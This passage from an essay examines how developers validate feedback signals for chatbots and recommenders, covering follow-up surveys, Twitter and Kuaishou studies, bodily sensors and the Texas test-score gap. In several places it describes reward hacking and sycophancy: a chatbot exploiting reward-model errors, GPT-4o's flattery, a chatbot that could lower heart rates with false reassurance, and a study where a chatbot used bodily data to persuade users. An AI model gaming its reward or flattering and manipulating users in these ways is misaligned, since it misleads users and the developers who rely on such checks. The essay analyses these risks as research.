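Customers who don't buy a product don't learn whether it was good, so asking them again weeks later would not correct a chatbot that wrongly put them off it.

How far ahead the simulation looks also matters. *RLHS* includes a proof that the error from stopping after *N* steps is at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

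where γ, a number below 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the most that anyone can gain is 10. A rater who sees only the first moment may miss up to 9 of those 10 points, but one who sees 20 steps further may miss only about 1.1. If γ is 0.99, so that the distant future counts for more, the same 20 steps still leave up to 81 points out of 100 unseen. Hindsight works well for purchases that soon prove right or wrong, and much less well for decisions whose effects build up over years.

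The evidence that simulated customers behave like real ones is also thin. The model's preferences matched those of a majority of people in all ten scenarios tested, but if the true rate of agreement were 75%, this would still happen about 6% of the time. A shop is also easy to simulate, because a language model can look up whether a television has the right resolution, whereas it can't look up whether someone was right to leave their husband.

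Developers could instead wait for consequences to show up in users' behaviour. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies a small model that learns from its users' reactions, and concludes that a system should trust a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It suggests returned items and cancelled bookings as a future signal, because people who are too polite to complain will still send back a bad purchase. But this signal arrives late, and it is biased because some people keep unwanted items rather than bother returning them.

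### The proposal to validate first and train later

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes following up with users about advice on their lives, which is hard to simulate and seldom leads to an easily recorded action such as returning a product. The paper calls for every major provider to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. Users who agree would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation, for example about regret or progress towards a goal. Developers would at first use the answers only for evaluation, and would train on them only where they had proved valid.

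The order is sensible because developers can measure how well follow-up answers track other measures before optimisation can distort them. However, Anderson and colleagues don't set a standard for validity. The obvious test is to compare the answers with something other than a questionnaire, such as whether a person who reports progress in looking for work has had any interviews. A follow-up that passes this test may no longer work as a check once a developer trains on it.

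They describe three ways to turn long-term outcomes into a training signal. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user see another person's perspective. Somebody would still have to show that these features lead to better outcomes. The one that takes the most is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out and prefer the ones that people regretted less.

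One option between these is to use a model that predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. Suppose the predicted chance of a good outcome rises from 50% to 60% after one reply and falls to 40% after the next. The first reply gets a reward of 0.1 and the second gets −0.2, so the chatbot gets feedback at every turn instead of once after three weeks. With the right mathematical form, these intermediate rewards don't change which behaviour is best overall. But Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards don't help if the final outcome is the wrong one to aim for. The predictor is also another reward model, and a chatbot can learn to exploit its errors, as Meta's version 12 appears to have done.

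One objection that Anderson and colleagues discuss is that follow-ups are too noisy and sparse to train on. They agree that measurement is difficult, but reply that developers already train on engagement, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't reduce the noise. If the true difference between two versions were 0.2 standard deviations, a developer who compared one user of each would find the better version ahead only 56% of the time, which is barely better than chance for a training label. Averaging the answers of 393 people per group would make the comparison fairly reliable. Follow-ups therefore seem much better suited to comparing versions than to scoring individual conversations.

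Privacy is a harder objection to meet. To learn from a follow-up, a developer has to link what someone said about their marriage in March to how they felt in April, and keep both. Anderson and colleagues want the data to be minimal and the surveys voluntary. But the people who volunteer may be the ones with the least to hide or the most interest in improving themselves, and collecting less about each person makes it harder to check whether the volunteers resemble everyone else.

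The last objection is paternalism, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good life before a chatbot can aim at it. A chatbot that scores well on follow-ups might push people towards whatever they will later say they are glad of, such as staying in a safe job. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a chatbot that carries out requests, one that thinks a problem through with them and one that challenges them. The chatbot would have to justify any disagreement briefly, and users could always overrule it. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. A voluntary mode would also not help people who prefer the flattering version, who were the majority in the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

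## Video and social feeds: surveys used to correct behavioural signals

Video and social media platforms first trained their recommendation systems, which choose what each user sees next, on behaviour such as clicks and watch time. They later added surveys to correct those signals. Chatbot developers instead started with people's ratings and sometimes checked them against behaviour.

*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) describes how YouTube changed the way it measures viewer satisfaction. It first used clicks, but people also clicked on videos with misleading titles. YouTube added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Because people can also regret what they watch, YouTube then began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It now counts viewing as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives four or five stars.

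### Why people watch more than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and may refill it, even if the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

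In the model, each user has a reflective side, whose preferences count as what the user really wants, and an impulsive side. After each video, the reflective side wants another with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side may still keep the user watching, with probability *p* for each further video. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. A video is worth *v* on average while the user still wants to watch, and nothing afterwards. Every video also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. This gives

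average number of videos watched = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos the user wanted and the second covers those watched on impulse. Suppose that *v* is 3 and *W* is 1:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
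| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |

Sessions grow from five videos to nine whether the platform makes its content more interesting, which leaves users much better off, or more moreish, which leaves them worse off. The platform can't tell from session length alone which has happened. If it raises *p* to 0.95, the net benefit of a visit becomes negative and the user stops coming, so the platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

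Moreishness isn't always harmful, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. It also isn't the only reason for long sessions. A series of long instructional videos can keep people watching when one short video would have covered what they needed.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which kind of content a platform has, because there are too few survey answers to optimise for those alone. One option is to ask people how much they had wanted to watch. In the third row of the table, the user wanted to watch five videos and watched nine, so the platform could work out that *p* is 0.8. The researchers warn against simply minimising unwanted viewing, because a user who never visits the platform has none.

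A platform could also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths, but the answers can mislead. With the third row's figures, each extra video in a session goes with 0.5 points more benefit on average, because continued interest is part of what makes a session long. So longer sessions look better within the moreish version, even though that version has lowered the average benefit from 10 to 6. As in the worked example at the start, only comparing versions reveals the loss.

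### What Twitter users said about the tweets chosen for them

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for such a gap on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of the platform, which ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger and so on.

A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. This chronological feed reflects people's choices about whom to follow, so comparing it with the ranked feed shows what the ranking added. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

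| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers of political tweets | +0.37 |
| Feelings towards the other political side | −0.17 |

People liked Twitter's ranked feed slightly better overall than the chronological feed, but they liked its political tweets less. Their behaviour suggested a much stronger preference for the ranked feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a long-running experiment in which users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Usage alone would have given Twitter no reason to suspect that people didn't want the political tweets it was choosing for them.

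Twitter never had these answers to train on, so they were a held-out measure. Participants rated both feeds in the same way. But they were paid volunteers, younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also had to judge every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many of them. Some may have described what they thought they ought to read.

The study also included a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political sides than the ranked feed, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore reduce the hostility that upsets them and leave the hostility they agree with.

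This may be partly because the study used only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds and saw about as much from across the political spectrum as in an engagement-ranked feed. Their choices overlapped with the engagement ranking less than a random order did.

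More recent evidence suggests that some kinds of behaviour match people's values much better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 for what X's ranking promoted. Likes and reposts generally matched people's values. Replies matched them much less, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values, perhaps to argue with them.

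X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so users who argue with a post could be shown more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation in an experiment, and their data on personal engagement include only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. In a replication, the ranking was slightly aligned with Republicans' values but still misaligned with Democrats'.

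### How platforms began to rank by survey answers

Platforms had found similar disagreements in their own data. In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the posts that reached the most people got fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than average. Meta also noted that people sometimes like a Facebook post and then use a button to ask to see less of it.

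These surveys were useful checks because platforms were not yet ranking content to improve the answers, but platforms soon began to use them in ranking. At a workshop organised by Cunningham and colleagues, five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual posts or videos. Like chatbot developers, platforms train models to predict the missing answers. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with real answers. If predictions and answers are normally distributed, choosing videos by such predictions achieves about a fifth of the improvement that perfect predictions would. This is still valuable to a platform that makes billions of choices, but the platform is then optimising its feed for a rough guess at what people would say.

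Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta used a survey first to check its recommendation system and then to train it. The survey asked viewers how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules for identifying those interests predicted a match, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. Meta then used the model in ranking and tested it on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and engagement by 5.2%. The rise in ratings is weaker evidence than the 48.3% figure, because the new ranking was designed to produce high ratings.

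YouTube tests its model's predictions against survey answers kept out of training. This doesn't test the survey itself, and viewers can be very satisfied with a false video. YouTube's example is a video claiming that the Earth is flat. On subjects such as news and science, it therefore uses assessments by trained evaluators and experts, which can override both watch time and surveys.

The wording of a survey also affects what it can measure. Participants in the workshop said that people gave different answers when asked whether a post made them angry and whether it would make other people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. Platforms test different questions and keep those that correlate with measures they already trust. Former employees have said that Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures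 of misinformation. This is a reasonable way to find a useful question, but the correlation can't then independently confirm that the question works.

### A video recommender trained on questionnaires

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a system developed at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. EASQ builds on a ranking model from *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025). Kuaishou uses that model in its main feed for hundreds of millions of people a day.

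Kuaishou's questionnaire appears at the bottom of the screen while a video is playing. It asks "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain with one tap. It comes up only after they have watched for at least seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that they have seen enough to judge. Kuaishou therefore rarely hears from people who disliked a video enough to swipe it away at once.

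Kuaishou shows the questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of the people who see it respond. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers. If the system simply added these answers to its other training data, the much larger number of clicks and likes would swamp them. EASQ avoids this by training in three parts:

1. The main model learns to rank videos from behaviour, by comparing pairs in which the user responded better to one video than to the other.
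2. A small separate part of the system learns from pairs in which the user was more satisfied with one video than with the other. Its training can't alter the main model.
3. A further training objective pushes the main model's ranking towards the questionnaire answers, using the separate part as a reference point.

Only the main model's scores determine what people see. Giving the third part more weight improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse.

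Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days in two settings, using 5.1% of the traffic:

| Measure | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |

Both versions in the test had learned from behaviour, so the extra watch time came from adding the questionnaires. This is useful to Kuaishou because it shows that training on satisfaction did not reduce viewing. The test can't support Li and colleagues' further conclusion that the gains reflect lasting value to users instead of short-term optimisation. The satisfaction figures come from the same questionnaire that EASQ was trained to score well on, and the extra watch time could mean that the videos were better or just harder to stop watching.

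### Can behaviour validate the questionnaire?

Before training on the questionnaire answers, Li and colleagues compared them with the same users' behaviour. People who said they were dissatisfied with a video had engaged with it less than they usually did with videos, and people who said they were satisfied had engaged more. Li and colleagues call this agreement convergent validity, citing Campbell and Fiske.

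The comparison shows that the answers aren't random. But the behaviour was the user's response to the same video, such as liking it or watching for longer, and didn't show how they felt about it days later. Kuaishou was also already training its ranking on this kind of behaviour. A video that exploits an impulse may get both a long view and a quick tap on "satisfied", in which case the two measures agree partly because they share the same error.

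Li and colleagues want satisfaction data because they consider behaviour noisy and biased, yet they validate the questionnaire by showing that its answers agree with behaviour. If the questionnaire is to correct behaviour, the important cases are those where the two disagree, such as when people watch a video to the end but say they are dissatisfied. Kuaishou could ask those people a week later whether they want more videos of that kind, and check whether the new answers fit better with the questionnaire or with watch time.

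Even a disagreement between measures can be misleading, because people only see videos that the recommender has already selected. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this when comparing engagement with quality. If a feed selects videos that score highly on either one, a low-quality video in the feed will usually have high engagement, because otherwise it would not have been selected. Engagement and quality can then appear to conflict among the videos people see, even if they are unrelated in the full collection.

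In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, then checked whether they watched videos there the next day. They showed the survey at random, even after videos that people had skipped, and weighted the answers to correct for differences between people who responded and people who didn't.

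| Information used to predict next-day return | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Past behaviour and other user data | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "How likely are you to return?" | 83.0% |
| The same, plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "Does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that people can predict their own behaviour, and the researchers obtained it before using the question in ranking. It is a poor reason to prefer the question as a check on whether returning is good for people. If many of them come back out of habit, the question that best predicts their return will reflect that habit too. "Was this video worth your time?" may have failed to predict return because it measures something that return leaves out, and a check on return needs to do exactly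 that. (It may also just be a poor question.)

Meta then used predicted answers to the return question in its ranking. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36%. The fall in reports is stronger evidence than the rise in sessions, because the researchers had chosen the question for its link with return. But the reports aren't a fully independent measure either, since the model used signs of negative feedback to predict people's answers.

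### When reports and behaviour can check each other

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, and the Twitter audit could suggest the opposite rule. Neither works in general. Suppose that watch time measures the value of a feed plus its moreishness, while a survey measures its value plus its momentary appeal. Suppose also that training always lowers the value by 0.5 points, but raises whatever else contributes to the scores it is aiming for:

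| The platform trains on | Value | Moreishness | Momentary appeal | Watch time | Survey score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time | −0.5 | +2 | 0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Survey | −0.5 | 0 | +2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Both | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

If the platform trains on only watch time or only the survey, the other measure can be used to detect the damage. If it trains on both, both rise and neither reveals the loss. Kuaishou's results look like the last row, but they would look the same if its videos had really improved. If people watch a false story to the end and rate it highly, both measures overrate it even before the platform trains on either.

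Long-term behaviour can also correct signals from short-term behaviour. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait. As Cunningham and colleagues report, these users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but were less active than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but higher than in the comparison group after three months. In both cases, a test lasting one or two weeks would have favoured the worse feed.

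Questions about people's lives in general are less closely tied to what a feed is optimised for, but ranking changes seldom affect the answers measurably. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare those who had a new ranking, intended to promote "meaningful social interactions", with those who had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. If the groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.018 standard deviations, so the average effect on the people surveyed was probably tiny. The result doesn't rule out larger effects on a few of them, or effects that reached both groups, such as a change in what people chose to post.

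## Heart rate, skin conductance and brain signals as checks

People choose whether to tap "satisfied" and whether to keep watching, but they have much less control over their heart rate. Bodily measures therefore appeal to researchers who worry that people answer surveys to please them. People can change their heart rate within seconds by breathing slowly or standing up, but few would do so to improve a chatbot's evaluation. Sensors also record continuously, without interrupting people to ask for a rating.

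### What the sensors record

| Measure | What it records | Usual response to stress | Common complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Rises | Movement and talking also raise it |
| Heart rate variability | Variation in the time between beats | Falls | Depends heavily on breathing |
| Skin conductance | How easily a small current passes through the skin, which sweat increases | Rises | Heat and movement also raise it |
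| Cortisol | A stress hormone, usually measured in saliva | Rises after a delay | Changes with the time of day |
| EEG | Electrical activity of the brain, picked up on the scalp | No single pattern | Muscle activity, including speech, drowns it out |

The first four mostly track arousal, meaning how activated the body is. Terror, delight and climbing stairs all increase arousal, so it doesn't show whether a feeling is good or bad. It is an even less direct measure of whether someone has benefited. A student can be tense while learning a lot, and someone who has just believed a false reassurance may be calm.

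*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies of healthy adults and found that the pattern of bodily changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Many psychologists had expected that several measures together would reveal which emotion a person was feeling. Across emotions, 59.4% of the bodily variables increased on average, and responses varied considerably within the same emotion.

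*Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* summarises Kreibig's earlier review of 134 studies, in which most studies of anger found that heart rate rose and its variability fell. Both reviews can be right, because anger can have a consistent effect on the heart and still be hard to identify from heart rate alone if other emotions have the same effect. Suppose that heart rate rises in 90% of angry people, 90% of frightened people and 30% of contented people, and that the three states are equally common. Someone whose heart rate rises then has a 43% chance of being angry, a 43% chance of being frightened and a 14% chance of being contented.

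### Fear on a virtual plank

Even when researchers know which emotion to expect, bodily signals may not match what people say. In *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, Daugherty, Jacksack and colleagues (2025) had 57 students put on a virtual-reality headset, ride a virtual lift up a skyscraper, walk along a plank about 80 storeys up and step off the end. The students were walking on a slightly warped, creaking plank on the floor.

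On an anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, the men's average rose from 28.6 to 44.8 and the women's from 34.3 to 54.1. Sensors on 36 of the students also showed significant rises in heart rate and breathing rate. The researchers recorded skin conductance but did not analyse it. The change in students' reported fear was almost uncorrelated with the change in their heart rate (−0.04) or breathing rate (−0.03).

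The sample was too small to show that the two are unrelated. Usable heart rate data came from 33 students, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.38 to 0.31 for the correlation. A study of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.47 or stronger. The heart rate comparison was also imperfect, because the baseline included the lift ride, when some students were probably already frightened, and walking along the plank would have raised heart rates even without fear.

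The mismatch may not be due to a flaw in the questionnaire, since the changes in heart rate and breathing correlated only 0.14 with each other. A researcher who treated heart rate as the true measure of fear would have ranked the students quite differently from one who used breathing.

*The Effects of Virtual Height Exposure on Postural Control and Psychophysiological Stress* reports better agreement. Its 42 participants stood on a virtual open-air lift platform up to 40 metres high. Distress, heart rate and skin conductance all rose, more so in people with a fear of heights. The study deliberately included people with different degrees of that fear, which makes a relationship easier to find than in a group of ordinary students.

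On average, reports and bodily signals rose together in both experiments. This agreement matters more than the missing correlation for a developer comparing two versions of a chatbot. But stepping off a skyscraper is a far stronger stimulus than reading a reply, and averages don't always agree in milder situations. Daugherty and colleagues cite a study in which people's heart rates rose by 17% on a dimly lit path and stayed the same on a well-lit one, although the two groups reported the same fear of crime.

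### Life satisfaction across American states

The best evidence that self-reports match something objective comes from measures taken outside the body. In *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-Being*, Oswald and Wu (2010) used a survey that asked 1.3 million Americans to rate their satisfaction with their lives on a four-point scale. They adjusted for income, age, employment and other personal characteristics, then calculated life satisfaction in each state.

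They compared the results with a ranking of the states that other economists had made without asking anyone how they felt. Those economists weighted sunshine, commuting time, crime, air quality and similar conditions using wages and house prices, on the theory that people accept lower pay or more expensive housing to live somewhere pleasant. The two measures correlated at 0.6, even though the ranking used data from 1990 and the survey ran from 2005 to 2008.

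The agreement depends on averaging. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the gap between the most and least satisfied states was only about 0.12. With some 25,000 people per state, the random error in a state's average is about 0.004 points, so small differences between states are detectable. The agreement is weak evidence that any one person's answer is accurate. It was also found in reports that nobody was optimising for.

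Oswald and Wu chose this comparison partly because they doubted that biology could settle whether reported happiness is accurate. Earlier researchers had found that reported happiness correlates with blood pressure and brain activity. Oswald and Wu accepted this as proof that the reports are not random, but noted that biological indicators aren't unambiguous measures of happiness either.

### What sensors have added to ratings of chatbots

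Recent studies of people using AI show that bodily signals are hard to interpret in ordinary conversation. *MEM-STRESS*, by Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026), describes a four-week study of 60 adults who discussed their stress with a chatbot every two days. Half wore a smart ring whose data their chatbot could use. The ring wearers' heart rate averaged 76.4 beats per minute during conversations, compared with 80.7 in the hour before and 80.4 in the hour after.

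That drop may reflect sitting still rather than a calming effect, since people usually sit still to chat and the analysis did not adjust for activity. The other group had no rings to provide a comparison, and Shimgekar and colleagues do not attribute the drop to the chatbot. The ring's count of high-stress minutes rose after the first sessions, possibly because the ring was still calibrating to each wearer. Reported stress, on a scale from 0 to 40, fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other, but the difference between groups was not significant.

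Smaller studies are even harder to interpret. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), 12 people trained in peer support chatted with a simulated client while an AI offered suggestions. Heart rate fell in nine of them once the chat began, but the bodily measures did not consistently match what people said they felt. One of the mismatches is doubtful, because some people who described themselves as calm had higher heart rate variability, which most researchers would expect of calm people. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) found no significant change in heart rate, its variability or skin conductance when people worked with the AI assistant Copilot. It concluded that stress was unchanged, which is a stronger claim than the lack of a significant change supports.

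*Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025) compared an empathetic virtual agent with a neutral one. Participants' heart rate variability differed between the two agents on almost every measure, but their EEG showed no significant difference, perhaps because they were talking. Some participants said afterwards that the empathetic agent had made them nervous. The heart data therefore showed that people responded differently to the two agents, but not which agent was better for them.

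*Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* (Mayer, Swysen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 163 healthy people received simulated bad news from a human doctor or from what they believed was an AI, which a person secretly operated. Participants rated the human consultations as more stressful, at 63.5 on average against 52.1. The cortisol results partly matched these ratings. Overall levels did not differ significantly, but cortisol fell about one and a half times as fast in the supposed AI consultations.

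On multiple-choice questions about the consultation, however, people who had used the text chatbot scored 86%, compared with 96% after a video call with a human doctor. Ratings and cortisol were both better with the AI format, so neither would have revealed that chatbot users remembered less. Lower stress may not have been a good sign either. People who found the situation more credible generally reported more stress, so some of the calmer participants may have taken the news less seriously.

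Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026), in *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting*, randomly assigned 297 people to talk to a human, talk to a chatbot or join a control group. Heart rate variability fell in both kinds of conversation, which suggests that both took some effort. But talking to a human reduced loneliness more. If heart rate variability had been used as the measure of benefit, not talking would have looked better than either conversation.

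### A pulse as a reward

Bodily signals can also serve as training data. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used the human pulse to teach a simulated car to drive through a maze. They first had four people drive the maze for about 20 minutes each with a pulse sensor on one finger. When a person is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood away from the fingers and the pulse there becomes smaller. In one recording, the pulse began to shrink before the driver hit a wall.

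McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse from the driver's view of the maze. They then combined its prediction with a reward for the task, such as driving fast:

total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size

The car learned faster with a mixture of the task reward and the predicted pulse than with the task reward alone, because the predicted pulse signalled danger before a crash. A λ of around 0.25 worked well. When the pulse had too much weight, the car stayed safe by barely moving.

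Suppose, for example, that driving earns a task reward of 1 and a predicted-pulse reward of 0.8, while standing still earns 0 and 1. With λ at 0.25, driving scores 0.85 and standing still 0.75, so the car drives. With λ at 0.1, driving scores 0.82 and standing still 0.90, so the car stops and never reaches the exit.

A chatbot rewarded for lowering heart rate would have similar shortcuts. It could avoid upsetting subjects, for example by chatting about hobbies, or give false reassurance, which calms people for as long as they believe it. It could also end every session with a breathing exercise. The chatbot in *MEM-STRESS* often suggested such exercises, and one user wrote that their heartbeat had slowed after trying another of its calming techniques. That relief may be real and welcome, but heart rate would improve whether or not the chatbot had helped with the cause of the stress.

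A chatbot changes a bodily signal by changing what the person feels. The person isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their inability to fake the signal offers no protection. If flattery relaxes people and also earns a thumbs-up, heart rate and ratings share the same error.

### Where bodily data can help, and what they cost

Bodily data are most useful for checking claims about the body, such as that a chatbot calms people before an exam or that a voice assistant doesn't add to a driver's strain. Researchers can also use them to choose which moments to ask about, such as when a user's skin conductance jumped during a conversation the user later rated as pleasant. They can't show whether an answer was correct or advice was good.

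To test a claim about calming, a developer would need to assign people to versions at random, keep posture and the amount of talking the same, and choose one measure in advance. Choosing in advance matters because sensors produce many numbers. With ten unrelated measures and no true effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level.

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 393 people per group, the same as with a survey, but each person also needs a sensor. Having everyone try both versions takes fewer people. If two readings from the same person correlate at 0.8, roughly what Mayer and colleagues found for cortisol within a session, 79 people would be enough, though readings on different days would probably agree less. *Experimental paradigm to test the effects of providing social support*, a trial protocol, specifies five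 saliva samples per person in one laboratory session. At that rate, 79 people trying two versions would provide 790 samples.

Equipment also fails. In *MEM-STRESS*, 48% of the ring wearers who answered the final questionnaire reported sensor or tracking problems. The ring logged runs as swimming, and the chatbot told one user that they had slept badly although the ring had given their sleep a high score.

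The loss of privacy is harder to measure, because sensors pick up things people have not chosen to reveal. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before people knew it was receiving this data, they rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% without it.

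The data may not explain the whole effect, because the chatbot was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it had no such instructions in the other conversations. Nobody tested whether its inferences were right. But a company that collects heart rate to check on its users' well-being would hold the same kind of data that this chatbot used to change people's minds. Wei and colleagues recommend letting users inspect how a chatbot adapts to their bodily signals, and offering a mode that actually doesn't use them.

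## Which measures must be kept out of training and selection

A developer could train on any of the measures described so far, and companies or researchers have already done so with watch time, questionnaires, transcript graders and even the human pulse. The case for holding some measures back is a short argument:

1. A check tells a developer something new only if it goes wrong in different places from the training signal.
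2. Optimising for a measure favours systems that exploit its errors.
3. A measure that the developer trains on therefore loses value as a check.

All of this is roughly right, but there are exceptions, and they affect which measures a developer should hold back.

### Why a check needs different errors

Suppose users like 100 versions of a chatbot, but only 50 of them help the users. A test passes 90% of the helpful versions. If the test's mistakes are unrelated to the users' mistakes and it passes 10% of the unhelpful versions, then 45 helpful and 5 unhelpful versions pass, so a version that passes has a 90% chance of being helpful. If flattery raises the test's scores as well as the users' ratings, and the test passes 80% of the unhelpful versions, then 45 helpful and 40 unhelpful versions pass, and the chance is only about 53%.

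The second test needs to be accurate among the versions that the ratings have already approved. Its overall record could be excellent even if it fails there, because it might reject nearly all the unhelpful versions that users also dislike. The developer would not have launched those anyway.

However, a measure needs more than different errors to be a useful check. A coin toss shares no errors with user ratings, but it can't detect faults. A measure can also detect one fault well and another poorly. Engagement did not reveal GPT-4o's sycophancy, but it did reveal the failure of Meta's version 12.

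### Texas schools and the test that nobody taught to

A system can get a higher score by improving or by exploiting the measure's errors, and optimisation rewards both. If the system can exploit few errors, training on the measure is safe. When Wen and colleagues used the answer key as the reward, their models became more accurate. Most measures are less reliable than an answer key, and training on them usually gives mixed results.

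Texas schools in the 1990s are a well-documented example. Pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills to graduate from high school, and the scores affected the state's evaluations of teachers and principals and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the country and has no consequences for them or their teachers.

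Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test but by only 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the state test, but pupils of colour gained 0.15 on NAEP. If NAEP measured the real improvement, about two fifths of the white pupils' gain on the state test was real, and a smaller share of the other pupils' gain was.

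The state test was also misleading about who had benefited. The gap between white and black pupils shrank on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the gap on the state test was about half the size of the gap on NAEP. A developer who breaks down results by user group could make the same mistake if the results come from a measure used in training.

Klein and colleagues did not establish why the two tests diverged, but they consider narrow test preparation a plausible explanation. Texas released the questions after each round and wrote very similar new ones, so practising the question types could raise scores without improving reading. Earlier research had found that teachers in low-performing schools did more of this preparation, which would help explain the shrinking gap.

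Pupils may try less hard on a test with no consequences, but this should not affect the gains if their effort stayed the same from year to year. The comparison is weaker for maths, because the NAEP results cover 1992 to 1996 and the state results 1994 to 1998. The two tests also cover somewhat different material.

Some of the improvement was real. Texas fourth-graders' maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, clearly more than in the country as a whole, and pressure from the state test may have contributed. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how the paper seemed to contradict another RAND team, which had celebrated the state's NAEP gains. But even on a favourable reading, those gains were much smaller than the gains on the state test.

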